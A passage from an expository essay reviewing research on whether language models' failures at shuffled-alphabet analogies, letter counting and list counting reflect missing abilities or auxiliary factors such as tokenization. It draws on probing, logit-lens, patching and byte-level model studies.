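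Damian Hodel and Jevin West, in *Response* (2023), asked whether GPT-3 was reasoning or reciting material from its training data. They shuffled the alphabet and made some of the steps two letters long, and GPT-3 did much worse than people on nearly every type of problem. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger test. They moved between 2 and 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new order above each problem. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. People did about equally well on every alphabet, while the models got worse as the alphabets became stranger. Lewis and Mitchell took this as a sign that the models lack robust analogical reasoning. (On the hardest problems everyone did badly, whatever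 the alphabet.)

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, attributed the failures to poor counting. They argued that solving problems with a shuffled alphabet requires converting each letter into its position in the list, and that language models are known to count badly. When GPT-4 could write and run code, it did about as well as people overall, and much better than it did without code. In one problem, the shuffled alphabet contained the runs k w b f z t and, further on, q a h v g m, and the example changed q a h v to q a h m. GPT-4 used code to find that m comes two places after v, moved two places on from the f in k w b f, and correctly answered k w b t.

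The results of GPT-4 with code on one type of problem with steps of two support their explanation. It got nine out of ten wrong, each time assuming steps of one instead of using the code to measure the spacing. In the tenth, it measured the spacing and got the answer right.

The experiment changed two things at once. In the version without code, the model had instructions to give only the answer, while in the version with code it typically wrote out a long chain of reasoning. The improvement may therefore have come from either of two auxiliary factors, accurate counting or room to work. A third version, with written reasoning but no code, would have helped to separate them.

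Lewis and Mitchell also deny that the problems require counting. A solver needs to know which letter comes next in the printed alphabet, but doesn't need to know that b is the sixth letter. When tested on this, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the previous letter 97% of the time even where the shuffling had moved the letters. Millière and Rathkopf reply that people must also keep track of how many steps to take, and can look back at the printed alphabet as they do. This is a reasonable point about steps of two, but the simplest problems in Lewis and Mitchell's study use single steps, which leave very little to keep track of.

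The shuffled alphabet was meant to make the problem unfamiliar, but the code may have removed that unfamiliarity along with the need to count. Once GPT-4 has converted letters to positions, a puzzle in a strange alphabet becomes 5 6 7 8 → 5 6 7 9, which is a very familiar kind of sequence.

Counting also can't explain everything Lewis and Mitchell found. In another test, solvers had to fill in the missing entry in a grid of digits. GPT-4 got 81% right when the gap was in the bottom right corner, as in the original version, but 48% when it could be anywhere, while people's scores went from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 could say where the gap was in all nine cases tested, and moving the gap adds no obvious counting. But these prompts also asked for only the answer, so having no room to write out reasoning could explain both this result and the letter-string results. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately kept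 to simple prompts and left written reasoning for later work.

By late 2026, some models could solve the shuffled problems. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave five of them 1,200 problems each from Webb and colleagues' test, and describe no use of code:

| Model | Correct, steps of one | Correct, steps of two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 (high reasoning effort) | 99.2% | 97.3% |
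| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

In the earlier study, people scored 51.5% on steps of two. GPT-5.4's results show that a language model can do these analogies. We can't infer much from them about what was wrong with GPT-4, because the two models differ in too many ways.

The counting explanation doesn't fit all the weaker models. If counting were the main obstacle, steps of two should be clearly harder than steps of one. They are for GLM-5.3, but Qwen3.8-27B's score hardly changes, yet with steps of two it solves only 3% of the problems that ask it to correct an out-of-place letter.

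The scoring may partly explain that 3%. The same alphabet begins with x y l k w and also contains the run j r q a h. Suppose the example changes x k l y w to x y l k w, and the model must change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters, which gives j r q a h. But swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example, and gives h a q r j. Webb and colleagues found that 23 of the 50 errors GPT-4 made with code followed a valid alternative rule of this kind, including all ten errors on problems that involved correcting a letter with steps of two. Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the intended answer, so a model that consistently chose another defensible rule would score zero.

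### Can any failure be excused?

*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) states the principle behind all of these defences. If a model fails at a task, we may infer that it lacks the relevant ability only if no equally good explanation of the failure is compatible with its having the ability. A critic will object that such an explanation can always be found. A defender can say that a model that failed without examples needed them, and that one that failed with examples had too few or the wrong ones. Someone who argues this way can credit a model with any competence, whatever the test results.

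The objection is right about explanations that nobody tests, because a defender who only names a possible cause risks nothing. But if an auxiliary factor caused the failure, performance should recover once that factor is removed, and this can be tested. Lampinen proposed that the models lacked orientation, supplied it, and saw scores at or above the human level. If the scores had stayed low, the proposal would have failed, and the case against the models would have been stronger than before the test.

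Recovery with help isn't always evidence of ability, because the help may supply the ability being tested. If a pupil failed an arithmetic exam, we could call calculation an auxiliary demand and provide a calculator. The pupil's marks would improve, but this wouldn't show that the pupil could do arithmetic. A useful control is to give the same help to a system that we have good reason to think lacks the ability. If a much weaker model with the same code tool also solved the shuffled analogies, the code would explain the recovery. Webb and colleagues tested only versions of GPT-4, so their result doesn't rule this out. The nine problems where GPT-4 didn't measure the spacing are better evidence than the overall recovery, because they link specific errors to the step it skipped.

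Outsiders sometimes can't run the test. Hu and Levy needed to read probabilities directly from the models, but two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped providing arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models. With a closed model, a critic and a defender may disagree about whether a badly posed question caused the failure, and neither can check. Blaming the question is then only a guess, and the failure keeps most of its weight as evidence that the model lacks the ability.

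The word "ideal" in the definition of competence leaves more room to excuse failures, because it is unclear how ideal the conditions may be. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on chains of front/behind relations and presented each problem in two ways, because a competent solver's answer should not depend on the presentation. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 both got at least 94% correct on the original version for chains of up to 128 steps. At 1,024 steps, GPT-5's accuracy fell to 76%, and in about a third of the pairs it got one presentation right and the other wrong. The paper counts this as a clear failure of competence over the full range. But the decline resembles the one people show with stacked clauses, which linguists attribute to memory while still crediting the speaker with a grammar that has no limit.

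Both verdicts can be right, but each needs evidence other than the decline itself. People who can't follow the mouse sentence in their heads can usually work it out on paper, which is a good reason to think they know the rule and lack only the memory. We should conclude the same about a model that handled 1,024 steps when it had more room to write. If extra room made no difference, "limited memory" would restate the failure without explaining it.

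### When counting is part of the ability

If Webb and colleagues are right that GPT-4 failed the shuffled analogies only because it counts badly, the failure would not be evidence of poor analogical reasoning. The test would still have found a real weakness in counting, which people need for tasks such as making a schedule, keeping to a word limit and finding the fourth item in a list.

A demand is auxiliary only relative to some ability. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a demand is auxiliary for a given system if the failure comes from parts that contribute nothing when the system succeeds. We can imagine applying this test to a narrow ability. If GPT-4 solves analogies in the ordinary alphabet without using whatever machinery it has for counting, then counting is auxiliary to its ability to solve analogies. But hardly any demand is auxiliary to general capability, because almost every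 part of a model contributes to success at something. Counting, for example, can't be auxiliary to general capability because many tasks involve it.

It matters more whether the obstacle goes away when the test ends. An experimenter may tell a model to answer without writing out any steps, or give it no examples. Users can usually let the model write out its steps and give it examples, so failures under those conditions may be weak evidence of how it will do in practice. Poor counting and interference between the model's internal processes remain after the test. If memorized answers keep overriding a model's sound method for addition, the model has the competence in Millière and Rathkopf's sense, but its users will still get wrong sums.

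A model that can run code doesn't need to count well by itself, but it does need to recognize when to use the code. GPT-4 could run code in all ten of the problems described above, but used it to measure the spacing in only one. ChatGPT in 2024 could likewise write a letter-counting program, but did not do so unprompted. Failing to use an ability that would have solved the problem is itself a limitation, and probably a more general one than poor counting, because it can affect any task where the model has to choose its own method.

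The model also relies on its tokenizer outside the test. legoktm got the right count by typing "strawberry" with spaces between the letters, but ordinary users don't type words that way. The original miscount may therefore be weak evidence about counting but still fair evidence about how the model handles spelling in normal text.

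## What the inside of the models shows about counting

If tokens hide a word's letters from a model, how the tokenizer splits the word should affect how often the model miscounts them. Uzan and Pinter (2026) tested this in *CHARBENCH* with questions about 175,000 strings of four to ten characters. They asked seven models how often a given letter occurs in a string, how many different letters it has, and where a given letter first or last appears. The models had to reply with only a number, so they couldn't spell the string out first.

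| Model | Count a letter | Count different letters | Find first position | Find last position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 65.5% | 64.7% | 63.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.5% | 47.3% | 42.9% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 81.2% | 44.8% | 54.2% | 41.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 79.1% | 52.1% | 29.0% | 20.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 74.5% | 57.3% | 57.9% | 38.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 71.7% | 30.6% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
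| Llama-3.3-70B | 61.9% | 43.1% | 34.1% | 20.7% |

Counting a given letter, the task chatbots were mocked for failing, was the easiest of the four. Mistral-7B beat Llama-3.3-70B at it with a tenth of the parameters, but it may not be better at counting. Most letters in a short word occur only once, so a model that nearly always answers "one" will often be right. Mistral-7B's accuracy fell steeply as the true count rose (a correlation of −0.53), while Llama-3.3-70B's barely changed (−0.01). We would expect this if Mistral-7B tended to give low answers. If so, the two models' ranking partly reflects how they guess.

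Uzan and Pinter then correlated correct answers with features of the strings. A negative correlation means that accuracy falls as the feature grows. These are averages over the seven models:

| Feature | Count a letter | Find first position | Find last position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the string | −0.21 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| True answer | −0.31 | −0.31 | 0.07 |
| Number of tokens | −0.05 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
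| Length of the token holding the letter | – | −0.23 | −0.15 |

The number of tokens hardly matters for letter counting. A correlation of −0.05 accounts for about 0.25% of the variation in correct answers, while one of −0.31 accounts for nearly 10%. Models are worse at locating a letter when the token containing it is longer, and for GPT-4o this was the strongest predictor. A model can count r's if it knows how many each token contains, but to locate an r, it must also know the order of the letters within the token.

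These figures are evidence against the idea that models miscount because words are split into several tokens, but they don't rule out tokenization as the cause. Every string reached the models as tokens, so the figures only compare strings split into more tokens with strings split into fewer. If the letters are equally hard to recover in both cases, tokenization could cause every miscount without errors correlating with the number of tokens. Splitting a word into more tokens also has two effects that may cancel out, because each token contains fewer letters but there are more tokens to add up.

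Results from newer models appear to contradict this, but word length could explain them. In *SyntaxBench*, Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026) asked open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters how many characters a word has. Without written reasoning, the models were right for 97.7% of English words that formed one token and 46.2% of those that took six or more, but words with more tokens are usually longer too.

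The comparison with random strings is more useful, because for five of the six tasks Larni and colleagues matched them to English words in length. Tokenizers split random strings into shorter tokens, averaging about 1.9 characters against 3.2 for English. Of 197 comparisons across models and tasks, 25 showed a significant difference, and the random strings were easier in 23 of those. We would expect the opposite if splitting text into more fragments made the tasks harder. The obstacle, where there is one, seems to be the number of letters in each token.

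Models can often recover those letters if they can write them out. Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, showed four models of roughly 7 billion parameters a few examples such as "hello : h e l l o" and asked them to spell single tokens of at least five letters. LLaMA3-8B spelled 94% exactly right, and the weakest model, Amber-6.7B, spelled 59%. When Datta and colleagues made models count letters in a single pass, a close relative of LLaMA3-8B was among those that scored near chance. Not knowing the spelling probably doesn't explain most of that model's miscounts. Finding out what else goes wrong in the single pass requires looking at the model's internal activity.

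### Probes, the logit lens and patching

For each token in its input, a model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the list at each token separately. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list at the final token by an output table, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. Tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next.

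A probe tests what information the list contains at some layer. In the version that Datta and colleagues used, the probe computes

z = Wh,

where h is the list and W is a table with one row for each possible count. The row that produces the largest entry in z gives the probe's answer. The researchers adjust W on one set of words and test it on another, so that the probe can't succeed by memorizing words. They keep it simple because a powerful enough classifier might work out the count by itself, and its success would then reveal little about the model.

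The *logit lens* needs no training. It applies the model's output table to the list of numbers at an earlier layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives a rough idea of which answer the model is moving toward at that point. A probe may find the right count in a layer where the lens doesn't, if the model stores the count in a form that the output table doesn't convert into an answer.

Both methods only observe. *Activation patching* changes something inside the model and measures the effect. A researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, such as "The number of a's in apple is", and saves its internal activity. The researcher then runs it on a corrupted prompt, "The number of a's in ada is", and copies in the saved activity of one component. If this moves the answer back towards the one for "apple", the component carries relevant information. Datta and colleagues measured the effect as

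P<sub>restored</sub> = (Δ<sub>patched</sub> − Δ<sub>corrupted</sub>) / (Δ<sub>clean</sub> − Δ<sub>corrupted</sub>),

where Δ is the score of the clean prompt's correct answer minus the average score of its two main rivals. If Δ is 2 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted one and 0.5 after the patch, the component has restored half of the difference. A negative result means that patching the component in made matters worse.

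### Right inside, wrong outside

Datta and colleagues found that probes at the last token of a word recovered the count of a letter more than 80% of the time in most layers, whether or not the model went on to answer correctly. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer, probe accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B dropped below 80%, so some of the information had been lost. But the model's answers were far worse than this loss could explain. The Qwen and Gemma models answered "1" almost regardless of the word, and the LLaMA models spread their answers about evenly over 1, 2 and 3.

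Datta and colleagues used the logit lens to track the gap between the probability of the answer the model gave and that of the correct answer, and found that it widened near the end of the network. In Qwen2.5-3B, the next-to-last layer's MLP widened it by about 4 percentage points, the last layer's attention heads by 9 and its MLP by 8. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, nearly all of the widening, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP. Patching also implicated one attention head in Qwen's last layer, since restoring its clean activity moved the answer 10 to 15% further from the correct one. They conclude that the models often compute the right count and that a few late components then suppress it. Models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and versions trained to follow instructions, showed the same pattern.

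"Suppress" is a strong word for this evidence. The lens measurements cover only about a hundred cases, all of which the model answered wrongly. In any wrong answer, the wrong number must end up with a higher score than the right one, so a gap has to appear at some point. The gap's late appearance is informative, but it doesn't show that the right number ever scored higher.

The probes can also often get the count right by picking up word length, since a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word. *Character Information in Language Models* (Acharya, Rimal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such shortcuts matter in 16 open models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In its first counting task, word length alone predicted the answer 44% of the time, compared with 31% for always giving the most common answer. In only 2 of the 16 models did the probes beat the best score that such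 crude facts about the word could achieve.

They then rebuilt the task so that length, the number of repeated letters and the choice of letter were of almost no help in predicting the count. On this version, the probes beat the floor in 14 models, by up to 26 percentage points. So the models do hold information about counts, but a probe without these precautions can greatly overstate how much. Acharya and colleagues point out that Datta and colleagues left out the standard control tasks on the grounds that their choice of words already prevented memorization. Preventing memorization doesn't stop a probe from using length as a clue. Datta and colleagues' accuracy of over 80% is far above the 44% floor, but the two studies used different words, so the floor in the earlier one could be higher.

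On the rebuilt tasks, the probes were also only about 10 to 15 points more accurate than the models' own answers. Even this gap may overstate the probes' advantage, because they were trained on hundreds of labelled examples while the models were given three.

The same study complicates the idea that late layers lose letter information. Acharya and colleagues put each word in a sentence that contained no question about it, such as "The word 'cat' appears in this sentence." Probes on the word's own tokens could still recover its first and last letters in every model. About 70% of this signal was already in the numbers the model looks up for each token before the first layer. The signal didn't grow reliably with model size.

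When the prompt asked for a word's last letter, a second signal about that letter appeared at the position where the model gives its answer. This signal grew with model size, but only in the later layers. In the smallest model, the answer position held less information about the last letter than the word's tokens did, while in the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 it held more. There was no significant growth of this kind for counting, which fits the earlier finding that going from 2 to 9 billion parameters didn't help.

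### Ten apples

If late layers can spoil a count of letters, they might also spoil a count of words that are each a single token. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) gave five small models the word "apple" ten times in a row and asked how many times it appears. Each "apple" was exactly one token. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 8, Llama-3.2-3B answered 14, and two larger Qwen models correctly answered 10.

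Probes tracked the true count closely in all five models. In the three that failed, the logit lens showed the wrong number becoming the leading answer at an MLP between 85% and 93% of the way through the network. In Llama-3.2-1B, this MLP changed the leading answer from 12 to 8 for every list of 8 to 15 words that Venkatesh tried, so it wasn't responding to the length of the list. The trigger was oddly specific, since the same model gave the right answer for ten repetitions of the digit 1, and Llama-3.2-3B could count the apples once commas separated them.

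Venkatesh also disabled the suspect MLPs, which tests the explanation more directly. In Llama-3.2-1B, this changed some wrong answers from 8 to 16 but never made a wrong answer correct. In Llama-3.2-3B, replacing the MLP's output with its average on other lists gave the right answer for 9 and 11 apples but not for 10, 12 or 15. These components clearly contribute to the errors, but if each were simply hiding a correct count the model had already computed, disabling it should have revealed that count much more often.

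The probes may also have detected the final token's position rather than a count. Each extra "apple" makes the prompt one token longer, and a model has to track position for other reasons, so a probe could infer the number of apples from position alone. Venkatesh trained the probes for each layer on only 13 prompts of repeated words, which differed in little besides the number of words.

The two larger models didn't count reliably either. When Venkatesh replaced the fifth "apple" with "banana", the correct answer was nine, but Qwen2.5-3B output ten and Qwen2.5-7B output eight.

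### Lists that get easier with more tokens

*List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models and more varied lists. Seven models received the same 1,300 prompts, each with a list of 3 to 15 items to count. Some lists used common English words, and others used random strings of consonants and digits, which take about four times as many tokens per item.

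| Model | Correct, common words | Correct, random strings | Probe correct when model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 86% | 93% | 86% |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | 70% | 92% | 85% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 58% | 77% | 89% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 45% | 70% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 43% | 54% | 96% |
| Gemma 2-27B | 38% | 46% | 90% |
| OLMo 2-32B | 30% | 45% | 95% |

Every model did better on the lists with more tokens, so extra tokens aren't what makes these lists hard to count. The extra tokens may not help in themselves, since the random strings could just be easier to tell apart.

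The errors also differ between models in ways that a shared problem with the input wouldn't predict. Qwen 2.5-32B counted every list of ten common words correctly but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. Its answers seem biased toward even numbers. If it were losing track of long lists, eleven items should be slightly harder than ten and slightly easier than twelve. When Llama 3.1-70B was wrong, its answer was almost always too low. OLMo 2-32B repeatedly gave the same few numbers from the middle of the range.

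When the models answered wrongly, probes recovered the true count in 85% to 96% of cases. With shuffled labels, the probes scored about 7%, so the way they were trained doesn't explain the result. For lists of common words, though, the probes could again have inferred much of the count from the length of the prompt. A probe trained on lists of 3 to 10 items also kept predicting about ten on lists of 11 to 15, whatever the true number. This probe therefore didn't find a general counter, though the models may still contain one.

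Ait Hou and colleagues next tried to undo the errors in the models that favour even answers. They reversed the output of one late MLP and halved its strength. This corrected 20% of the errors on odd-length lists in Qwen 2.5-32B and 25% in Qwen 2.5-14B, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B, which makes the same kind of mistake. An explanation that holds for one model may therefore fail for another with similar errors. The change also made some correct answers wrong. In one test on Qwen, it corrected 84 answers and spoiled 182.

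Prompting the models to list the items before giving the number was a much simpler change and worked far better. Qwen 2.5-32B, Gemma 2-27B and OLMo 2-32B all got nearly everything right. Listing the items gives the model many forward passes instead of one. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, was still biased toward even answers when it wasn't told to list the items, so extra passes help only if the model uses them for the right steps.

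### Information that the model doesn't use

These models may encode the right answer but fail to output it. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (Garcia, 2026) describes this idea in geometric terms. Garcia asked Qwen3-8B how many cats a short passage mentions. Probes recovered the count almost perfectly, but the model chose the right digit only 13.7% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing among nine digits.

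The output table has one row for each digit, and a digit scores highly when the residual stream points in roughly the same direction as its row. Garcia compared the digits' rows with the direction the probe uses to read the count. The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 or −1 if they lie along the same line and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosines Garcia found were at most 0.032 in size, compared with an average of about 0.013 for random directions. On this account, the model contains the count, but in a direction that barely affects the digits' scores.

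Garcia then retrained only the nine rows for the digits 1 to 9. With the answer restricted to those digits, accuracy rose to 60.7%. Accuracy rose from 49.3% to 98.0% for counting letters and from 57.7% to 99.2% for counting list items.

This result is less independent of the probe results than it looks, because a row of the output table turns the residual stream into a score by the same kind of sum that a probe uses. Retraining nine rows therefore amounts to training a probe in the last layer and using its output as the model's answer. It confirms what the probes had already found, that the information is there in a simple form. When the repaired model could write freely, it got nothing right, because other tokens still outscored the digits. Garcia had to retrain part of the attention mechanism in every layer to reach 83% in free writing. That much training could teach the model to count,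 not just uncover an existing ability.

So a count can be "present" in a model in several senses. The three numbers that "strawberry" becomes already determine how many r's it has, because anyone with the tokenizer's list can look up the spelling, but this isn't evidence of an ability to count. If a probe works on new words, the model has arranged the information so that a simple formula can extract it. For the model to use the count, its later layers must extract it too, and a probe doesn't test whether they do. In Millière and Rathkopf's terms, a model that has the count but regularly outputs something else might have the competence without the performance. To establish that, we would want to see the model itself produce the right answer once the interference is removed, as Llama-3.2-3B did when commas separated the apples.

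Most of these failures also come from artificial conditions. On more natural prompts about dogs, flowers or books, Qwen3-8B chose the right digit 88.7% of the time without any repair. Garcia reports that the model was correct 91% of the time when it could write out its reasoning, against 22% when it had to produce the digit immediately. All the models whose internals these researchers examined had public weights and were fairly small by current standards, from 0.16 to 72 billion parameters. The companies behind the best models don't let outsiders run such experiments on them. The results are therefore good evidence about how a small model miscounts in a single pass, but weak evidence about why ChatGPT's voice mode still counted three e's in "seventeen" after spelling the word aloud. A habitual answer that overrides the evidence would produce similar behavior, though.

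### What a partial explanation is worth

Tokenization makes letters harder to get at, especially their order within long tokens, and models make similar mistakes about apples that no token hides. It is at best a partial explanation of why they miscount. The success of a workaround doesn't change this. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, calls a system sensitive to a change at some stage, such as the tokenizer or the written reasoning, if the change alters the error rate:

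Δ = (average error without the change) − (average error with it).

A positive Δ shows that the change helps, but other stages may also have contributed to the error. Typing "strawberry" with spaces between the letters changes the tokens, but it also changes the text and prompts the model to treat the letters as a list. A cleaner test would keep the text the same and change only the tokens, or compare ordinary models with byte-level models, which read roughly one letter at a time.

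The worked example from earlier shows what this does to the argument about capability. Someone who saw a miscount and was 70% sure that the tokenizer caused it should have put the probability of high general capability at 0.37. Suppose the evidence above lowers that confidence to 40% and offers nothing in its place. The probability falls to

0.4 × 0.47 + 0.6 × 0.14 ≈ 0.27.

But there is a rival explanation, interference in the late layers. Give it a 40% chance as well, and suppose that it is twice as common in weak models as in strong ones. That was the case in which an explained failure left the probability at 0.31. The result is then

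0.4 × 0.47 + 0.4 × 0.31 + 0.2 × 0.14 ≈ 0.34.

The defender can answer most of the objection by changing explanations. The assumption that weaker models are affected more is only a guess. The smallest models failed to count ten apples while two larger ones succeeded, and larger Qwen models counted lists better than smaller ones. But the letter-counting studies found little improvement with size.

The new explanation may also weaken the defender's case, because it doesn't confine the problem to spelling, as "it can't see the letters" suggests. If a late component replaces the right answer with a habitual one, the same error could occur wherever a model has to give a short answer and some answers are much more common than others.

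Garcia looked for the bottleneck in three broader tests and found it in at most one. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the probe's directions already lined up fairly well with the rows for the answers A to D, and retraining those rows cut accuracy from 70% to 56%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, probes found almost no trace of the answer. The model hadn't solved the problem in one pass, so there was no answer for late layers to suppress. On DROP, which asks questions about a passage, the same kind of retraining had a partial effect, raising accuracy from 20% to 28%.

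This suggests that the cause reaches other kinds of counting and perhaps some reading tasks, but not most of what the general tests measure. The mathematics result is the least reassuring, because a model that solves such problems in writing takes many small steps, including sums and counts of the kind where the bottleneck appears. Retraining the digit rows raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy even on single-digit addition, from 93.3% to 100%. If a late component causes an error in one such step of a long calculation, the final answer may be wrong unless the model corrects the error.

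The same problem can also arise in practical work. Ait Hou and colleagues asked Qwen 2.5-32B and Gemma 2-27B how many arguments they would pass to a software tool, the kind of number an AI agent may have to state correctly. Both models still had trouble with odd numbers.

The evidence from arithmetic about tokenization is mixed. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models on adding long numbers and found that GPT-5's errors mostly came from misaligning the digits. GPT-5 did significantly better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, which fits a tokenizer that groups digits in threes, because numbers of those lengths leave no odd-sized group. Yet models that read digits one at a time tended to misalign them more often overall. Tokenization seems to affect which sums GPT-5 gets wrong, but smaller tokens alone don't make a model better at adding.

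## What happens when the suspected cause is removed

If tokens cause a model's letter errors, a model of the same design that reads text without tokens should not make them. Byte-level models allow this test because they read text one byte at a time. An English letter is one byte, so "strawberry" reaches the model as ten units instead of three. The model's vocabulary is 256 possible bytes rather than tens of thousands of tokens.

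An explanation offered after a failure only has to fit that failure, but this experiment can contradict it. If the byte-level model makes the same letter errors, tokens were not the main cause. If the errors disappear and the model also gets much better at everything else, tokens caused the errors but also held the model back in general, so the critics were right to worry. A defender can say that the errors revealed little about general capability only if they disappear and the model's other scores stay about the same.

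### A benchmark for letters

Most of these experiments use CUTE, a benchmark of spelling and letter-manipulation tasks that Lukas Edman, Helmut Schmid and Alexander Fraser published in 2024. *Byte Language Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the model sees four solved examples and then answers a similar question. It may have to spell "there" with spaces between the letters, or add an l after every t in "little", giving "litltlle". Other tasks ask it to delete, replace or swap letters, or to say whether a word contains a given letter.

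Several tasks also have a version that uses whole words instead of letters. For example, swapping "is" and "fun" in "It is fun." gives "It fun is." A model that can swap words but not letters has understood the instruction, so the letters must be the problem. Wang and colleagues also gave their models random strings such as "bdj". These strings have shorter tokens, so they should be easier than ordinary words if long tokens hide the letters.

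None of CUTE's tasks involves counting. This limits what we can learn from CUTE about the "strawberry" error, because small models also miscount lists of whole words, where hidden letters don't matter.

### Five matched pairs

In October 2026, Wang and colleagues reported on five pairs of models with 200 million to 3 billion parameters. The two models in each pair had the same basic design and trained for the same number of steps, but one read tokens and the other read bytes. The general score in the table is the average over 21 sets of questions on subjects including science, medicine, common sense and reading comprehension.

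| Parameters | Letter swaps correct, tokens | Letter swaps correct, bytes | General score, tokens | General score, bytes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 4.0% | 99.5% | 46.7 | 47.5 |
| 400 million | 3.2% | 99.5% | 49.1 | 49.9 |
| 700 million | 6.0% | 99.7% | 51.1 | 52.7 |
| 1 billion | 9.6% | 99.6% | 52.8 | 54.3 |
| 3 billion | 18.0% | 100% | 56.8 | 58.6 |

The byte-level models swapped letters almost perfectly at every size, while the token-based models rarely managed it, but the general scores within a pair differed by only 0.8 to 1.8 points. The smallest byte-level model got 99.5% of the swaps right, but its general score was 9 points lower than the largest token-based model's, which got 18% of the swaps right.

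The token-based models could follow the instruction, since they swapped whole words correctly 94% to 99% of the time. They were also far better at swapping letters in random strings than in real words. The largest model was correct 90% of the time on random strings and 18% on real words. This would be very odd in a person, but we would expect it if long tokens hide the letters.

These results suggest that we learn little about a model's general capability from its failure to swap two letters. If we pick one of the ten models at random, its expected general score is 52.0, the average of all ten. If we then see it fail to swap two letters, we can be almost certain that it reads tokens, but its expected general score falls only to 51.1. That is a small drop compared with the range of scores across the ten models, which runs from 46.7 to 58.6.

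If we already know that the model reads tokens, a failure on this task is still evidence of a worse model, but very weak evidence. The smallest token-based model fails 96% of the time and the largest 82%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.17. (The invented figures in the worked example gave 1.12 for an explained miscount.) A correct answer is decent evidence of a better model, because the largest model is 4.5 times as likely as the smallest to produce one.

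The pairs were not perfectly matched. The same text is about four and a half times as long in bytes as in tokens, so the byte-level models did much more computation. They were also trained differently, starting with a stage in which they read bytes in groups of four. Wang and colleagues attribute the byte-level models' small general lead to the extra computation. When token-based models ran through their layers four times for each token, they overtook the ordinary byte-level models on the general questions.

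Extra computation is a poor explanation for the letter scores, though. The smallest byte-level model swapped letters far better than the largest token-based one, with about a sixteenth of the parameters. At that size, it does less computation on a given text even though its sequence is longer.

More importantly, Wang and colleagues trained both models in each pair on a mixture that included similar letter tasks before giving them the CUTE test. The 99% is therefore evidence that a byte-level model can learn these tasks when trained on similar ones, but not that it picks them up from ordinary text. The general scores come from the models before this training.

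### Smaller models and hybrids

In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained smaller models, with roughly 100 million parameters, on a billion words. They then continued the training either with letter tasks alone or with ordinary text that contained 1% letter tasks.

| | Byte-level | Token-based |
|---|---|---|
| CUTE, after letter tasks alone | 94.0 | 35.5 |
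| CUTE, after text with 1% letter tasks | 31.2 | 23.1 |
| Average of three general benchmarks | 41.2 | 42.4 |

The byte-level model was better at predicting the last word of a passage, but worse on science questions and physical common sense. Edman and Fraser see no clear winner on the general benchmarks. The gap is about as small as the one Wang and colleagues found, but in the opposite direction. We might expect this if giving a model individual letters has no large effect on general scores.

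The same study shows that "byte-level" covers very different designs. Because long sequences are expensive, most recent byte-level models are hybrids. They read bytes, combine them into word-sized units for most of the layers, and convert back to bytes at the end. Of the eight hybrids that Edman and Fraser built at this size, six scored below the token-based model on CUTE. (With four times as much text and larger models, all the hybrids came out ahead of it, though none caught up with the pure byte-level model.)

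One pair of hybrids comes close to the ideal experiment. The first processed word-sized units in ten of its twelve layers and scored 0.1% on CUTE. The second was identical except that the attention heads in those ten layers worked on single bytes, and it scored 44.0%. The general average was 39.8 for one and 39.7 for the other. Changing what the attention heads worked on thus greatly improved letter skills and left general performance almost unchanged.

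### Letters and practice

Byte-level models often get letter practice that the token-based models they are compared with did not, which makes it hard to tell whether the byte-level input or the practice helped. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, provide a way to separate the two. They converted Olmo 3, an open token-based model with 7 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, into a byte-level model called Bolmo. They kept the large middle part of the network, added small new networks around it to read and write bytes, and trained the result on 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text, less than 1% of a typical training budget.

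About 0.04% of the training text was letter tasks in the style of CUTE. As a control, Minixhofer and colleagues gave the original Olmo 3 the same further training without changing how it reads text.

| | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 with further training | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE | 56.9 | 72.9 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Programming | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
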